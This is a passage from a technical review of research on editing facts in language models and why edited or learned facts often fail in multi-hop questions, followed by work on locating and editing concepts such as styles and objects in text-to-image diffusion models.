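When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning steps, MEND's score on real changes rose from 16.0% to 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. ROME's score on invented edits rose from 7.4% to 19.9%. Cai and colleagues saw a similar effect in the model whose facts they edited through a lookup memory. So when a model fails to combine facts without written steps, that is poor evidence that the edit left the fact unchanged. The new fact may be in the weights, but in a place that the computation passes before it can use the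 fact.

Timing can't be the full explanation, though. ROME-edited GPT-J could recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains, and the unedited model answered 39.5% of the questions when it wrote out its steps. If recall were the only further obstacle, the edited model should answer about 33%, but it answered 19.9%. The excessive strength of the edited word might explain some of the difference.

Success with written steps is no better evidence of a single store. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a list outside the model. The model splits a question into parts. For each part, it drafts an answer, looks up the most similar edit, and corrects the draft if the two conflict. When the list contained only the edits for one question, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of MQuAKE-CF questions and 85.9% of MQuAKE-T questions, although its weights still held all the old facts. Accuracy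 on MQuAKE-CF fell to 14.2% when the list contained the edits for 3,000 questions.

Later methods develop the same idea. CHECK, from Simon and Ewetz (2025), *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, verifies that the steps fit together before answering them; for example, a step that produces a place can't precede one that requires a person. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model once to reason in writing about edits supplied from outside, then retrieve the relevant edits for each new question. Systems like these can combine a new fact with old ones without storing the new fact in their weights.

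Written reasoning can also make a model reject a fact that an edit has successfully installed. *CRANE* (2026) reports this for models that reason about images before they answer. When the edited fact contradicted the picture, the model identified the conflict in its written reasoning and did not use the fact. A wrong final answer from such a model may therefore result from how it resolved the conflict rather than from where, or whether, it stored the new fact.

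## Replacing the intermediate entity inside the model

When a model answers a two-hop question without writing out its steps, the bridge entity can exist only in its hidden states. Researchers can look for it there and replace it with another entity. If the answer changes to match the new entity, the model was using the bridge entity. The same method can show whether an edited model fails because it has the wrong bridge entity or because it can't take the second step.

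### Signs of a silent first step

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they used the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to calculate the probability of the start of Stevie Wonder's name, and compared it with the probability from a prompt about a different song, "Thriller". At the best layer, naming the right song raised the probability of the start of the bridge's name in 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. Chance would give 50%.

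For the second step, they shifted the same hidden state in the direction that makes Stevie Wonder more prominent and checked whether the model's answer became more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. The larger models were better at identifying the bridge but no better at using it. Results also varied widely by question type. For questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, both steps succeeded in more than 80% of prompts in all three models.

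In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested when each entity appears by copying a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 12 when it could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them. Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge sometimes appears too late for the second step. In two of their six models, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

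They tested this explanation by "back-patching". They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back at the same token in an earlier layer and let the model continue, so that the state went through the layers in between again. This could correct 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck.

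### The two-hop curse

A model tested on questions about real people may have seen the answers in training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training also included 450 chains with worked two-hop questions to teach the models the task. On 243 other chains, the models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The paper was first titled "The Two-Hop Curse", and later researchers use that name for the failure.

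Timing can't be the whole explanation for the failure, at least for newly learned facts. Balesni and colleagues stored the facts in the right order by training the first facts of the chains into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers above them, but the model still did no better than chance. They also point out that if training scattered facts evenly across the layers, about half of the chains should already be in the right order by accident.

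Models did better when only the first fact was new. After training on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of questions such as who created Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language. It answered about 65% correctly when asked directly about the second fact, such as who created Scala. Since the people were fictional, the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

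Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the failures come from a mismatch between two hidden states. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to form a hidden state that produces the word "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to produce "Showing" from the hidden state that forms when it processes "Hay". Nothing in the training makes these two states alike, so the second step may be unable to use the output of the first.

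### Swapping Texas for California

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows a case in which the second step does use the result of the first. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than reading out the intermediate entity, because it shows that the answer depends on that entity.

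Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Balesni and colleagues add that the analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku found shortcut routes alongside the two-step one. Later work extends the result beyond a single example. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated the search on 100 questions about capitals and found a group of features for the bridge in 97 of them. Suppressing these features made the correct answer less probable and amplifying them made it more probable, even where the model had first answered wrongly. But capitals are among the best-known facts, so these questions may be unusually easy to answer in two steps.

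### Inserting an entity layer by layer

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi uses a similar replacement to find out when the second step needs the bridge entity. For example, the bridge might be Japan, which the question describes as "the country of citizenship" of some person.

1. The unedited model processes a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and the experimenter saves the hidden state at "Japan" in every layer.
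2. The model then processes the two-hop question. At one layer, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at the last token of the description with the saved state from the same layer.
3. The model continues without further interference, and the experimenter repeats the test at each of the other layers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on chains of unedited facts. The last column comes from a second experiment.

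| Model | Description only | Entity inserted, best result | Layers where insertion works | Entity named in the question | Layer where reading ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 20 | 2–10 | 34 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 26 | 0–10 | 33 | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 20 | 6–12 | 22 | 26 |

All the scores are low, partly because Shi did not check whether the models knew the second fact, so the useful comparison is between layers. Inserting the entity early recovers 60 to 90% of the model's accuracy when the question names the entity, while inserting it late has little effect. Late insertion is more likely to fail because later tokens have already drawn on the original state than because the inserted state lacks information about Japan. The saved state comes from the same layer where it is inserted, so it should already contain whatever the model has retrieved about Japan by that point.

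To find where this reading ends, Shi took questions that the unedited models answered correctly and blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge position from a chosen layer upwards. Reading ends at the first layer from which this block can start while at least 90% of the answers remain correct. In Qwen2.5, the "reading window" runs from about layer 2 to layer 24 of 28.

The window applies to only one route to the answer. Cutting attention from the early layers onwards removed just 40 to 48% of the correct answers, even though it left later tokens almost unable to draw on the bridge position. In the remaining cases, the model may have worked out the bridge at another token or gone straight from the person's name to the answer by association.

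### What fine-tuning leaves at the bridge

Shi then tested edited facts, using 213 questions from the MQuAKE dataset in which the new object is the bridge. One edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and the model must then name the official language of her country of citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 answered "Latvia". After CaKE, which adds puzzles that use the new fact, it answered "Russian". Both kinds of error were common. Models edited by either method gave the name of the bridge in 25 to 56% of their errors.

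Across the three models, fine-tuning scored 30% on these questions and CaKE scored 27 to 34%. Before editing, the models had correctly answered 51 to 54% of the same chains with the original facts. The edited models could still state the new fact 97 to 100% of the time.

To see what the edits had changed at the bridge, Shi measured how far its hidden state $h$ in the question was from $e$, the state that the unedited model forms when it processes the new entity's name in the neutral sentence:

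$$D = \frac{\|h - e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}$$

If $e$ were $(3,4)$ and $h$ were $(3,2)$, for example, the distance would be $4/25 = 0.16$. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE, so training on the new fact moved the bridge slightly away from the new entity. However, the share of questions in which the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one rose from 23% before the edit to 38% after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE.

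Shi recovered much of the lost accuracy in edited Qwen2.5 models by inserting the new entity's state at the bridge and changing nothing else. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, about what the unedited model achieves with its own facts on questions of the same form (51%). Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depends on which entity is inserted.

Shi concludes that fine-tuning leaves the second step intact and only gets the bridge wrong. The claim about the second step is slightly too strong, because fine-tuning seems to do some damage beyond the bridge. The same insertion gives 68% in the unedited Qwen2.5, about 13 points more than in the edited models, and the other two models also do worse after editing.

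The repair also bypasses the edit, because the experimenter supplies Latvia directly and the model doesn't have to retrieve it. It therefore tests only whether the model can take the second step from the correct intermediate entity, not where or how well the model stored the skater's new citizenship.

### Training the bridge to match

If the wrong bridge state causes the failures, training the model to form the right one should prevent them. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual fine-tuning loss:

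$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}})$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ trains the model to produce the new fact in words, and the weight $w$ is 3. $L_{\text{read}}$ is the distance $D$, measured at the end of short descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", in the layer where reading ends. $L_{\text{keep}}$ uses the same kind of distance to penalise any change in the bridge states of three other people. The training uses no two-hop questions, and the edited model itself supplies the wording of the descriptions.

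The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

Models combine facts written by LEGIBLE with other facts more often than they combine facts learned in their original training. This also holds under a stricter score that rejects any answer naming the bridge or the old answer, and in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On questions about the people invented by Balesni and colleagues, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% with fine-tuning to 49%. The model reached 67% when the question named the real entity.

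Shi tested the hypothesis about inputs and outputs with a control experiment that kept the layer, the weight and the descriptions the same but changed the target state. Training the bridge towards the direction that makes the model produce the entity's name gave 22 to 23%, and training it towards the name's input embedding gave 25 to 27%. Both results are below ordinary fine-tuning, so adding a loss at the bridge isn't enough to help. The target has to resemble the state that forms after the model has processed the name in a sentence.

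That state may contain more than the entity's identity, because by layer 24 the model may already have retrieved some facts about Latvia, including its language. Matching the state would then copy these facts into the bridge, so part of the second step would take place during training. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because matching the bridge at the start of the reading window, where the model has had fewer layers to retrieve facts, still gave 57 to 59%.

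### Why AlphaEdit does well on these questions

AlphaEdit, which edits early MLP layers at the subject's name, has no target at the bridge either. Yet on the 213 questions, it does nearly as well as the models do with their original facts. After its edits, the bridge in Qwen2.5 is closer to the new entity than to the old one in 68% of the reading window, compared with about half for fine-tuning. AlphaEdit also preserved 93 to 99% of the facts the models knew about similar subjects, while LEGIBLE preserved 46 to 66%.

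Despite this, AlphaEdit does poorly on MQuAKE as a whole, as Shi's own tests confirm, because of the mix of questions. Like other edits to early layers, it does badly when only the second fact has changed, answering 6 to 12% of such questions correctly, against 73 to 94% for LEGIBLE. Most of the standard test questions end in an edited fact, so the average mainly reflects this weakness.

Shi attributes AlphaEdit's success to writing the fact where the model stores its own facts, but the comparison with fine-tuning doesn't establish this. The two methods also differ in their objectives and in how many weights they can change, and the comparison doesn't include AlphaEdit applied to other layers. AlphaEdit's success can be explained by its early edit at the subject's name, which lets the remaining layers process the new entity much as they would an original one.

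### Facts that upper layers cannot look up

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a different diagnosis in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The model learned every fact individually and was also trained on two-hop questions. The researchers left 5% of the facts out of these questions to test whether the model would combine facts it had learned only individually.

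| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in two-hop questions | Practised | About 100% |
| Learned only singly | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Learned only singly | Near zero |
| Learned only singly | Learned only singly | Near zero |

The model could therefore answer a two-hop question when the first fact was one it had never used in such a question, but not when the second was. To find out why, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the bridge state at layer 5 with the state for the same entity taken from another fact. Early in training, this usually changed the model's answer. Later the answer stayed the same, first when the replacement state came from a fact practised in two-hop questions, and then also when it came from an unpractised one. Each improvement coincided with better accuracy on the corresponding two-hop questions. The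 model had evidently learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

The remaining failures had to come from the second step. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the layers above only convert it into an output. Two tests support this. A linear function could predict the final hidden state from the hidden state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but not for two-hop questions. Blocking the relation's token from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts, but a similar block between the two steps of a two-hop question reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

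So when the model learns a fact in isolation, its upper layers learn to turn an answer that is already present into a word. They never learn to look up that fact from an entity, which the second step requires. Zhang, Wang and colleagues confirmed this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. This substantially raised accuracy on the questions the model had failed.

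They also tried a looped design, in which the lower and upper halves of the model share weights and the output of the first pass becomes the input to the second. Sharing weights makes whatever the model learns about a fact in its first pass available in its second. A looped model of the same general type correctly answered 97% of questions in which only the second fact was unpractised, and 84% of those in which both were. On natural-language facts, the figures were 79% and 66%.

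### Where the two diagnoses agree

Both studies attribute the failure to one part of the model representing an entity in a different form from the one another part can use. In both, the model has learned the facts, and training it to match the two forms makes it combine those facts much more often.

The two studies disagree about which step is at fault. Shi finds a bad bridge and a second step that mostly works, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues find a good bridge and a second step that fails for unpractised facts. Much of this disagreement comes from which fact each study made new. Shi edits the first fact and relies on a second fact from the model's original training, which probably presented it in many contexts. The closest case in the small transformer is an unpractised first fact followed by a practised second one, and there too the model succeeds only once its bridge states match. The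 small transformer typically fails when the second fact is unpractised, which is rarely the case in the 213 questions.

The small transformer's results also help explain what Balesni and colleagues found with invented chains of facts. Their models failed completely when both facts were new, but sometimes succeeded when only the first was new. The comparison is loose, because the small model needed 3.5 million training steps, far more than any edit involves. After a brief edit, even a first fact may lack the matching bridge that the small model eventually forms.

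### Where a fact is read and where it is kept

The reading window shows at which depths later tokens draw on the bridge. It doesn't show which weights hold the skater's citizenship or Latvia's official language. The language might come from MLP layers at the bridge position, which add attributes of Latvia to the hidden state, or from later layers at the end of the question. An inserted state would work in either case.

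Two edits that may store a fact in quite different weights can produce a similar bridge and similar success at combining facts. With a much smaller weight on its extra terms ($w = 0.1$), LEGIBLE's bridge is closer to the new entity in 67% of Qwen2.5's reading window, compared with 68% for AlphaEdit. LEGIBLE then answers 51% of the questions and AlphaEdit answers 53%. However, AlphaEdit changes a few early MLP matrices, while LEGIBLE can change attention and MLP weights in every layer.

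The small transformer does provide evidence about storage, because the researchers controlled how it used each fact. It could use a practised fact on its own, by looking it up in the lower layers, or as a second step, by looking it up in the upper layers. The natural interpretation is that the model stored most facts twice, once for each use, and the 5% only once. This supports the idea of separate copies, which the IFMET results left uncertain, but only for a small model trained on invented facts. It is unknown whether large language models also keep two copies.

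The replacement experiments suggest that the second step is reusable. It still works when California replaces Texas, or when a state taken from a neutral sentence replaces one the model inferred from a description. Because these experiments swap naturally occurring representations and don't search for a direction that changes the answer, they are less likely to succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. But if a single mechanism handles every intermediate entity, it is unclear why models so often fail to combine unedited facts.

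The failures are common even in recent models. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off, on chains of real facts that each model knew individually. The models answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, they answered every two-hop question correctly. They can follow a chain, then, but combining facts from their own weights is unreliable. (With the facts in the prompt, though, the model need not retrieve the second one from memory.)

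Some of these failures happen because the model doesn't represent the intermediate entity correctly. Inserting the right entity into Shi's unedited models raised their accuracy from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5, from 43% to 57% in Llama 3 and from 45% to 58% in Qwen3, which removes roughly a quarter to a third of the failures. The models can recall 86 to 91% of the second facts, so accuracy should have come much closer to that range if the second step worked for all of them. Some of the shortfall may come from the intervention, which changes only one token at one layer. The upper layers may also be unable to look up some second facts, as in the small transformer.

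Shi also used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5 already knew, without adding new information. Accuracy on the original chains rose from 54% to 67%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. On questions whose second relation never appeared in training, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. The model could already state these first facts, but had stored them in a form that it often couldn't use for the second step.

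The improvement didn't spread to the relation's other facts. After LEGIBLE rewrote 120 facts, Qwen2.5 did about as well on chains through the rest (54% before and 56% after). In another test, a linear conversion from bridge states to the states formed by names, fitted on half of the authors, didn't help with the other half. Many facts may share the second step, but whether a particular fact can feed into it seems to depend on how the model learned that fact.

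## Editing and combining visual concepts in text-to-image models

Researchers have run similar experiments on text-to-image models. They change what a model draws for one concept, check whether it still draws the others, and prompt it to combine two concepts in one picture. A concept is an object (the robot R2D2), an artistic style (Van Gogh's) or a visual fact, such as who appears when the prompt is "the President of the United States".

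### From a prompt to an image

Most of these experiments use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. In training, a real image $x_0$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so the image disappears into the noise. The model receives the noisy image, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it, for example 50 times. Stable Diffusion, which most of the early experiments used, does this on a compressed form of the image and expands the result at the end.

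A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and a second network, a UNet, uses these vectors to predict the noise in the image. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP layer. The UNet shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. Its self-attention layers let parts of the image exchange information, and its cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt.

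Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, write cross-attention as

$$Q = W^q f, \quad K = W^k c, \quad V = W^v c, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $f$ holds the image features, $c$ holds the text vectors and $d$ is the length of a key. Each part of the image has a query, and each word has a key and a value. The better a query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the part of the image receives. Suppose one part gives a weight of 0.9 to "dog" and 0.1 to "beach", and their values are $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$. It then receives $(9,1)$. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) describes the weights for one word as a map of how relevant that word is to each region of the image.

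### Tracing concepts through Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They wrote captions about objects, styles, colours and actions, such as "airplane in the style of van gogh". They left out viewpoints and object counts because the model often got these wrong even without interference. As in language models, they added noise to the subject's word vectors, in this example those for "van gogh", and then restored one layer's clean activity at a time. For a UNet layer, they restored it at every denoising step.

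They measured recovery with the CLIP score, which is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the original caption. To set a threshold for calling a layer causal, they asked people to judge restored images for ten captions per attribute. They then used the lowest average CLIP score among the layers that passed this check.

Many layers in the UNet could restore a concept, but which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the UNet restored actions but not style, objects or colours. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, although the UNet receives the prompt through them. Much of the recovery came from self-attention layers and residual blocks.

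In the text encoder, a single site worked for all four attributes: the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. Tracing in GPT models had identified the same token, but in the middle MLP layers.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues describe knowledge as localised in the text encoder and distributed in the UNet. But the text encoder produces only vectors for words, so the UNet must hold at least part of the information needed to produce an image in Van Gogh's style. The site in the text encoder may be where the tokens of a name first combine into a representation that later layers can use. If so, restoring that site would repair the representation of the name without supplying any information about brushwork.

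### Diff-QuickFix

Basu, Zhao and colleagues then edited the site they had found. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes only the output matrix of the first self-attention layer. To turn R2D2 into an ordinary robot, it takes the vector $k$ that reaches this matrix at the last token of "R2D2", and the vector $v$ that the original matrix $W_0$ produces for "robot". With $N$ such pairs, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W - W_0\|^2$$

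and the solution is

$$W = \Big(\lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's formula with $\lambda I$ in place of the summary of old keys. In the earlier two-neuron example, with $\lambda = 1$, it returns $(2.33, 1)$ for the key $(1,1)$, as MEMIT did. The method needs no sample of other captions, but without one it can't steer the disturbance away from directions that other concepts use.

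An edit takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time needed to fine-tune the UNet, and removes styles and objects about as well by CLIP score. After an edit that replaced Donald Trump with Joe Biden as president, the images' similarity to a caption with the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to one with the new fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The method also removed ten styles and objects at once. In another test, it removed 50 artists' styles together, and the images' similarity to the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Scores for concepts that weren't edited hardly changed.

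The researchers also applied the same edit to the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder, and none of those edits had the intended effect. ROME had succeeded at nearly every layer of GPT-J, but it is a stronger edit. It searches for a vector that forces the result, whereas Diff-QuickFix copies a layer's ordinary output for another word. Using a weaker edit makes the comparison between layers more informative, but it may also explain why the edits at later layers failed. By that point, the hidden state already contains what the first layer added about R2D2, and one ordinary contribution may be too small to outweigh it. An optimised edit at a later layer might still work.

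Success at the first layer doesn't show that the edit removed the concept, either. Diff-QuickFix changes what the model draws in response to the name "R2D2", but it leaves the UNet's weights unchanged, so any ability the UNet had to draw R2D2 is still there.

### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Only some text-to-image models have the single site in the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 text encoder. They conclude that it appears only when a CLIP encoder is used alone. With two encoders, repairing a layer in one leaves the other's output noisy, which may be why no single layer was enough in SD-XL. About 5% of the layers in SD-XL's UNet could restore a concept, but no layer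 in DeepFloyd's UNet had a strong effect.

Their alternative, LocoGen, adds no noise and instead changes the text vectors that a few adjacent cross-attention layers receive. For example, those layers receive the vectors for "a painting", while the rest receive those for "A house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. For $M$ cross-attention layers and a window of $m$ layers, LocoGen tries all $M - m + 1$ positions and keeps the one with the largest effect on the CLIP score. It repeats this with different window sizes to find the smallest that passes a threshold.

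The windows contained between two and five layers. The table shows where they start, in the researchers' own numbering, which isn't comparable between architectures.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | Depends on the prompt | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) |

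Five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the swap, and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of cases. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data, because the locations in OpenJourney match those in Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though OpenJourney was fine-tuned on images from another generator. But fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited its locations from them.

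The first study found most cross-attention layers unimportant, whereas LocoGen finds that a few of them control whole categories. The results are compatible because tracing tests whether one clean layer is sufficient to restore a concept when the rest of the model has a damaged prompt, while LocoGen tests whether a few layers are necessary when the rest has the right prompt. LocoGen examines only cross-attention, so it can find where a word's influence enters the image but not where the UNet stores the information it needs to respond to that word.

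A closed-form edit called LocoEdit then rewrites the key and value matrices in the selected layers, so that "Van Gogh" produces keys and values like those for "a painting". It worked in every model except DeepFloyd, though it weakened styles less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL than in the other two. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5. In T5, tokens after the subject can also carry information about it, so changing the response to the subject's last token isn't enough. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the right layers were selected in DeepFloyd.

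In the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons removed an artist's style. Image quality fell as more neurons were switched off, probably because the same neurons serve other purposes.

An edit can also succeed without a search for special layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) changes cross-attention weights with a closed-form solution and reports erasing up to 100 artists while the model performs about as well as before on ordinary captions. Most of these layers had appeared relatively unimportant in tracing, so, as with ROME, an edit can work in layers that tracing does not identify as important.

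### Choices that the prompt leaves open

The location also depends on whether the prompt names the concept. The prompt "a photo of flowers" doesn't specify a colour, so the model determines one as it removes the noise. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated many images from such prompts, labelled them with a separate classifier, and trained probes to predict the label from each layer's activity. The probes were more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention.

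This is partly to be expected, because the text vectors are the same for every image from one prompt and so can't explain why one has red flowers and another has yellow ones. But the result also has causal support. Shifting the activity of two to four self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 brought the balance of men and women in images of people much closer to even, reducing the distance from the target balance from 0.564 to 0.087. Someone looking for "gender" only by swapping prompts in cross-attention would have missed these layers.

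Probes alone can't establish this kind of control. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), a study of video diffusion models, cautions that the blocks where a probe reads a property most easily may not be the ones that matter most for it. When the study added noise to one block at a time, blocks at several stages of the computation affected physical plausibility.

### Diffusion transformers and newer designs

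Many recent image models replace the UNet with a stack of transformer blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, examined three of them: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. For each block, they calculated how much a word $j$ contributes to a part of the image $i$:

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_h a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Big\|$$

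Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives to the word, $v^h_j$ is the word's value, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. They averaged this quantity over image parts, prompts and random starting points, then ranked the blocks by the average. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert".

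The results varied between models and between concepts. SANA's important blocks formed a narrow group, while PixArt-α's were more scattered. In FLUX, a neutral prompt in just two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals depended on more blocks. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to suppress about 80% of artists' styles, but Picasso's typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. Simple, abstract styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed ones. (This last pattern is tentative, since it comes from asking GPT-4o to look for something that the groups of artists had in common.)

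Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with an exhaustive search over all windows of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best window lowered the style score by 0.0812. The six top-ranked blocks lowered it by only 0.0700, even though they did not have to be adjacent. The ranking is therefore a fast approximation, about 28 times faster than the search, but it does not identify the smallest site. They acknowledge that they have no known locations to check their results against, and suggest building test data that has them.

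Fine-tuning only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning all of them, with less damage to other concepts. But fine-tuning five blocks also changes far fewer weights, which alone could explain the reduced damage.

In FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block because text and image have parallel branches that meet in shared attention. Edits such as LocoEdit rely on every layer receiving the same text vectors, so they don't transfer directly. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) remove concepts without searching for where they are stored. They replace the narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network with a transcoder, then disable the features that respond to the unwanted concept. In FLUX, this removed styles with up to 21 percentage points higher accuracy than competing methods.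 The replaced layer only passes on information about the prompt, so this result doesn't show where the image network stores the style.

Another family, visual autoregressive models, draws a coarse image first and then adds detail at finer scales. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, therefore searched over layers, scales and image positions together, again by measuring how strongly attention draws on a concept's words. They report that concepts first emerge at certain coarse scales and in relatively few positions. Since they averaged over prompts, the positions may partly reflect where subjects usually appear in a picture.

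They used the top 5% of positions to test removing nudity from the model Infinity-8B. Swapping in a neutral prompt there reduced nudity detections from 211 to 55, but raised the model's FID on ordinary captions (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better) from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning restricted to the same positions left 75 detections and an FID of 29.9. The swap is therefore less precise than suggested by the claim that it leaves the rest of the scene intact.

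Automatic scores can miss such changes in individual images. For ten of its experiments on FLUX, *DifFRACT* (2026) had human annotators compare images generated from the same random start, without knowing which one came from the altered model. Where three people judged the same images, they mostly agreed.

### Learning a new concept from a few photographs

Users often want a model to draw something it has never seen, such as their own dog. Custom Diffusion, a method by Kumari and colleagues, can teach a model a new concept from as few as four photographs. The researchers first fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion's UNet and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original size. The cross-attention layers changed most, though they hold only 5% of the weights. In these layers, only the key and value matrices take text as input, so Custom Diffusion changes only those matrices,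 about 3% of the model.

It also learns a vector for a new token, written V\*, so the user can ask for "a V\* dog". To stop the new concept from spreading to related words, the training includes 200 real images with similar captions. Without them, a model that had learned "moongate", a circular garden gate, drew moongates when asked for a moon.

In images of single concepts, Custom Diffusion scored 0.775 for likeness to the photographs, compared with 0.748 for fine-tuning the whole UNet. Both scored 0.795 for matching the prompt. So changing the key and value matrices is enough to add a new concept. This doesn't show that those matrices store the dog's appearance, because the rest of the UNet could already draw dogs.

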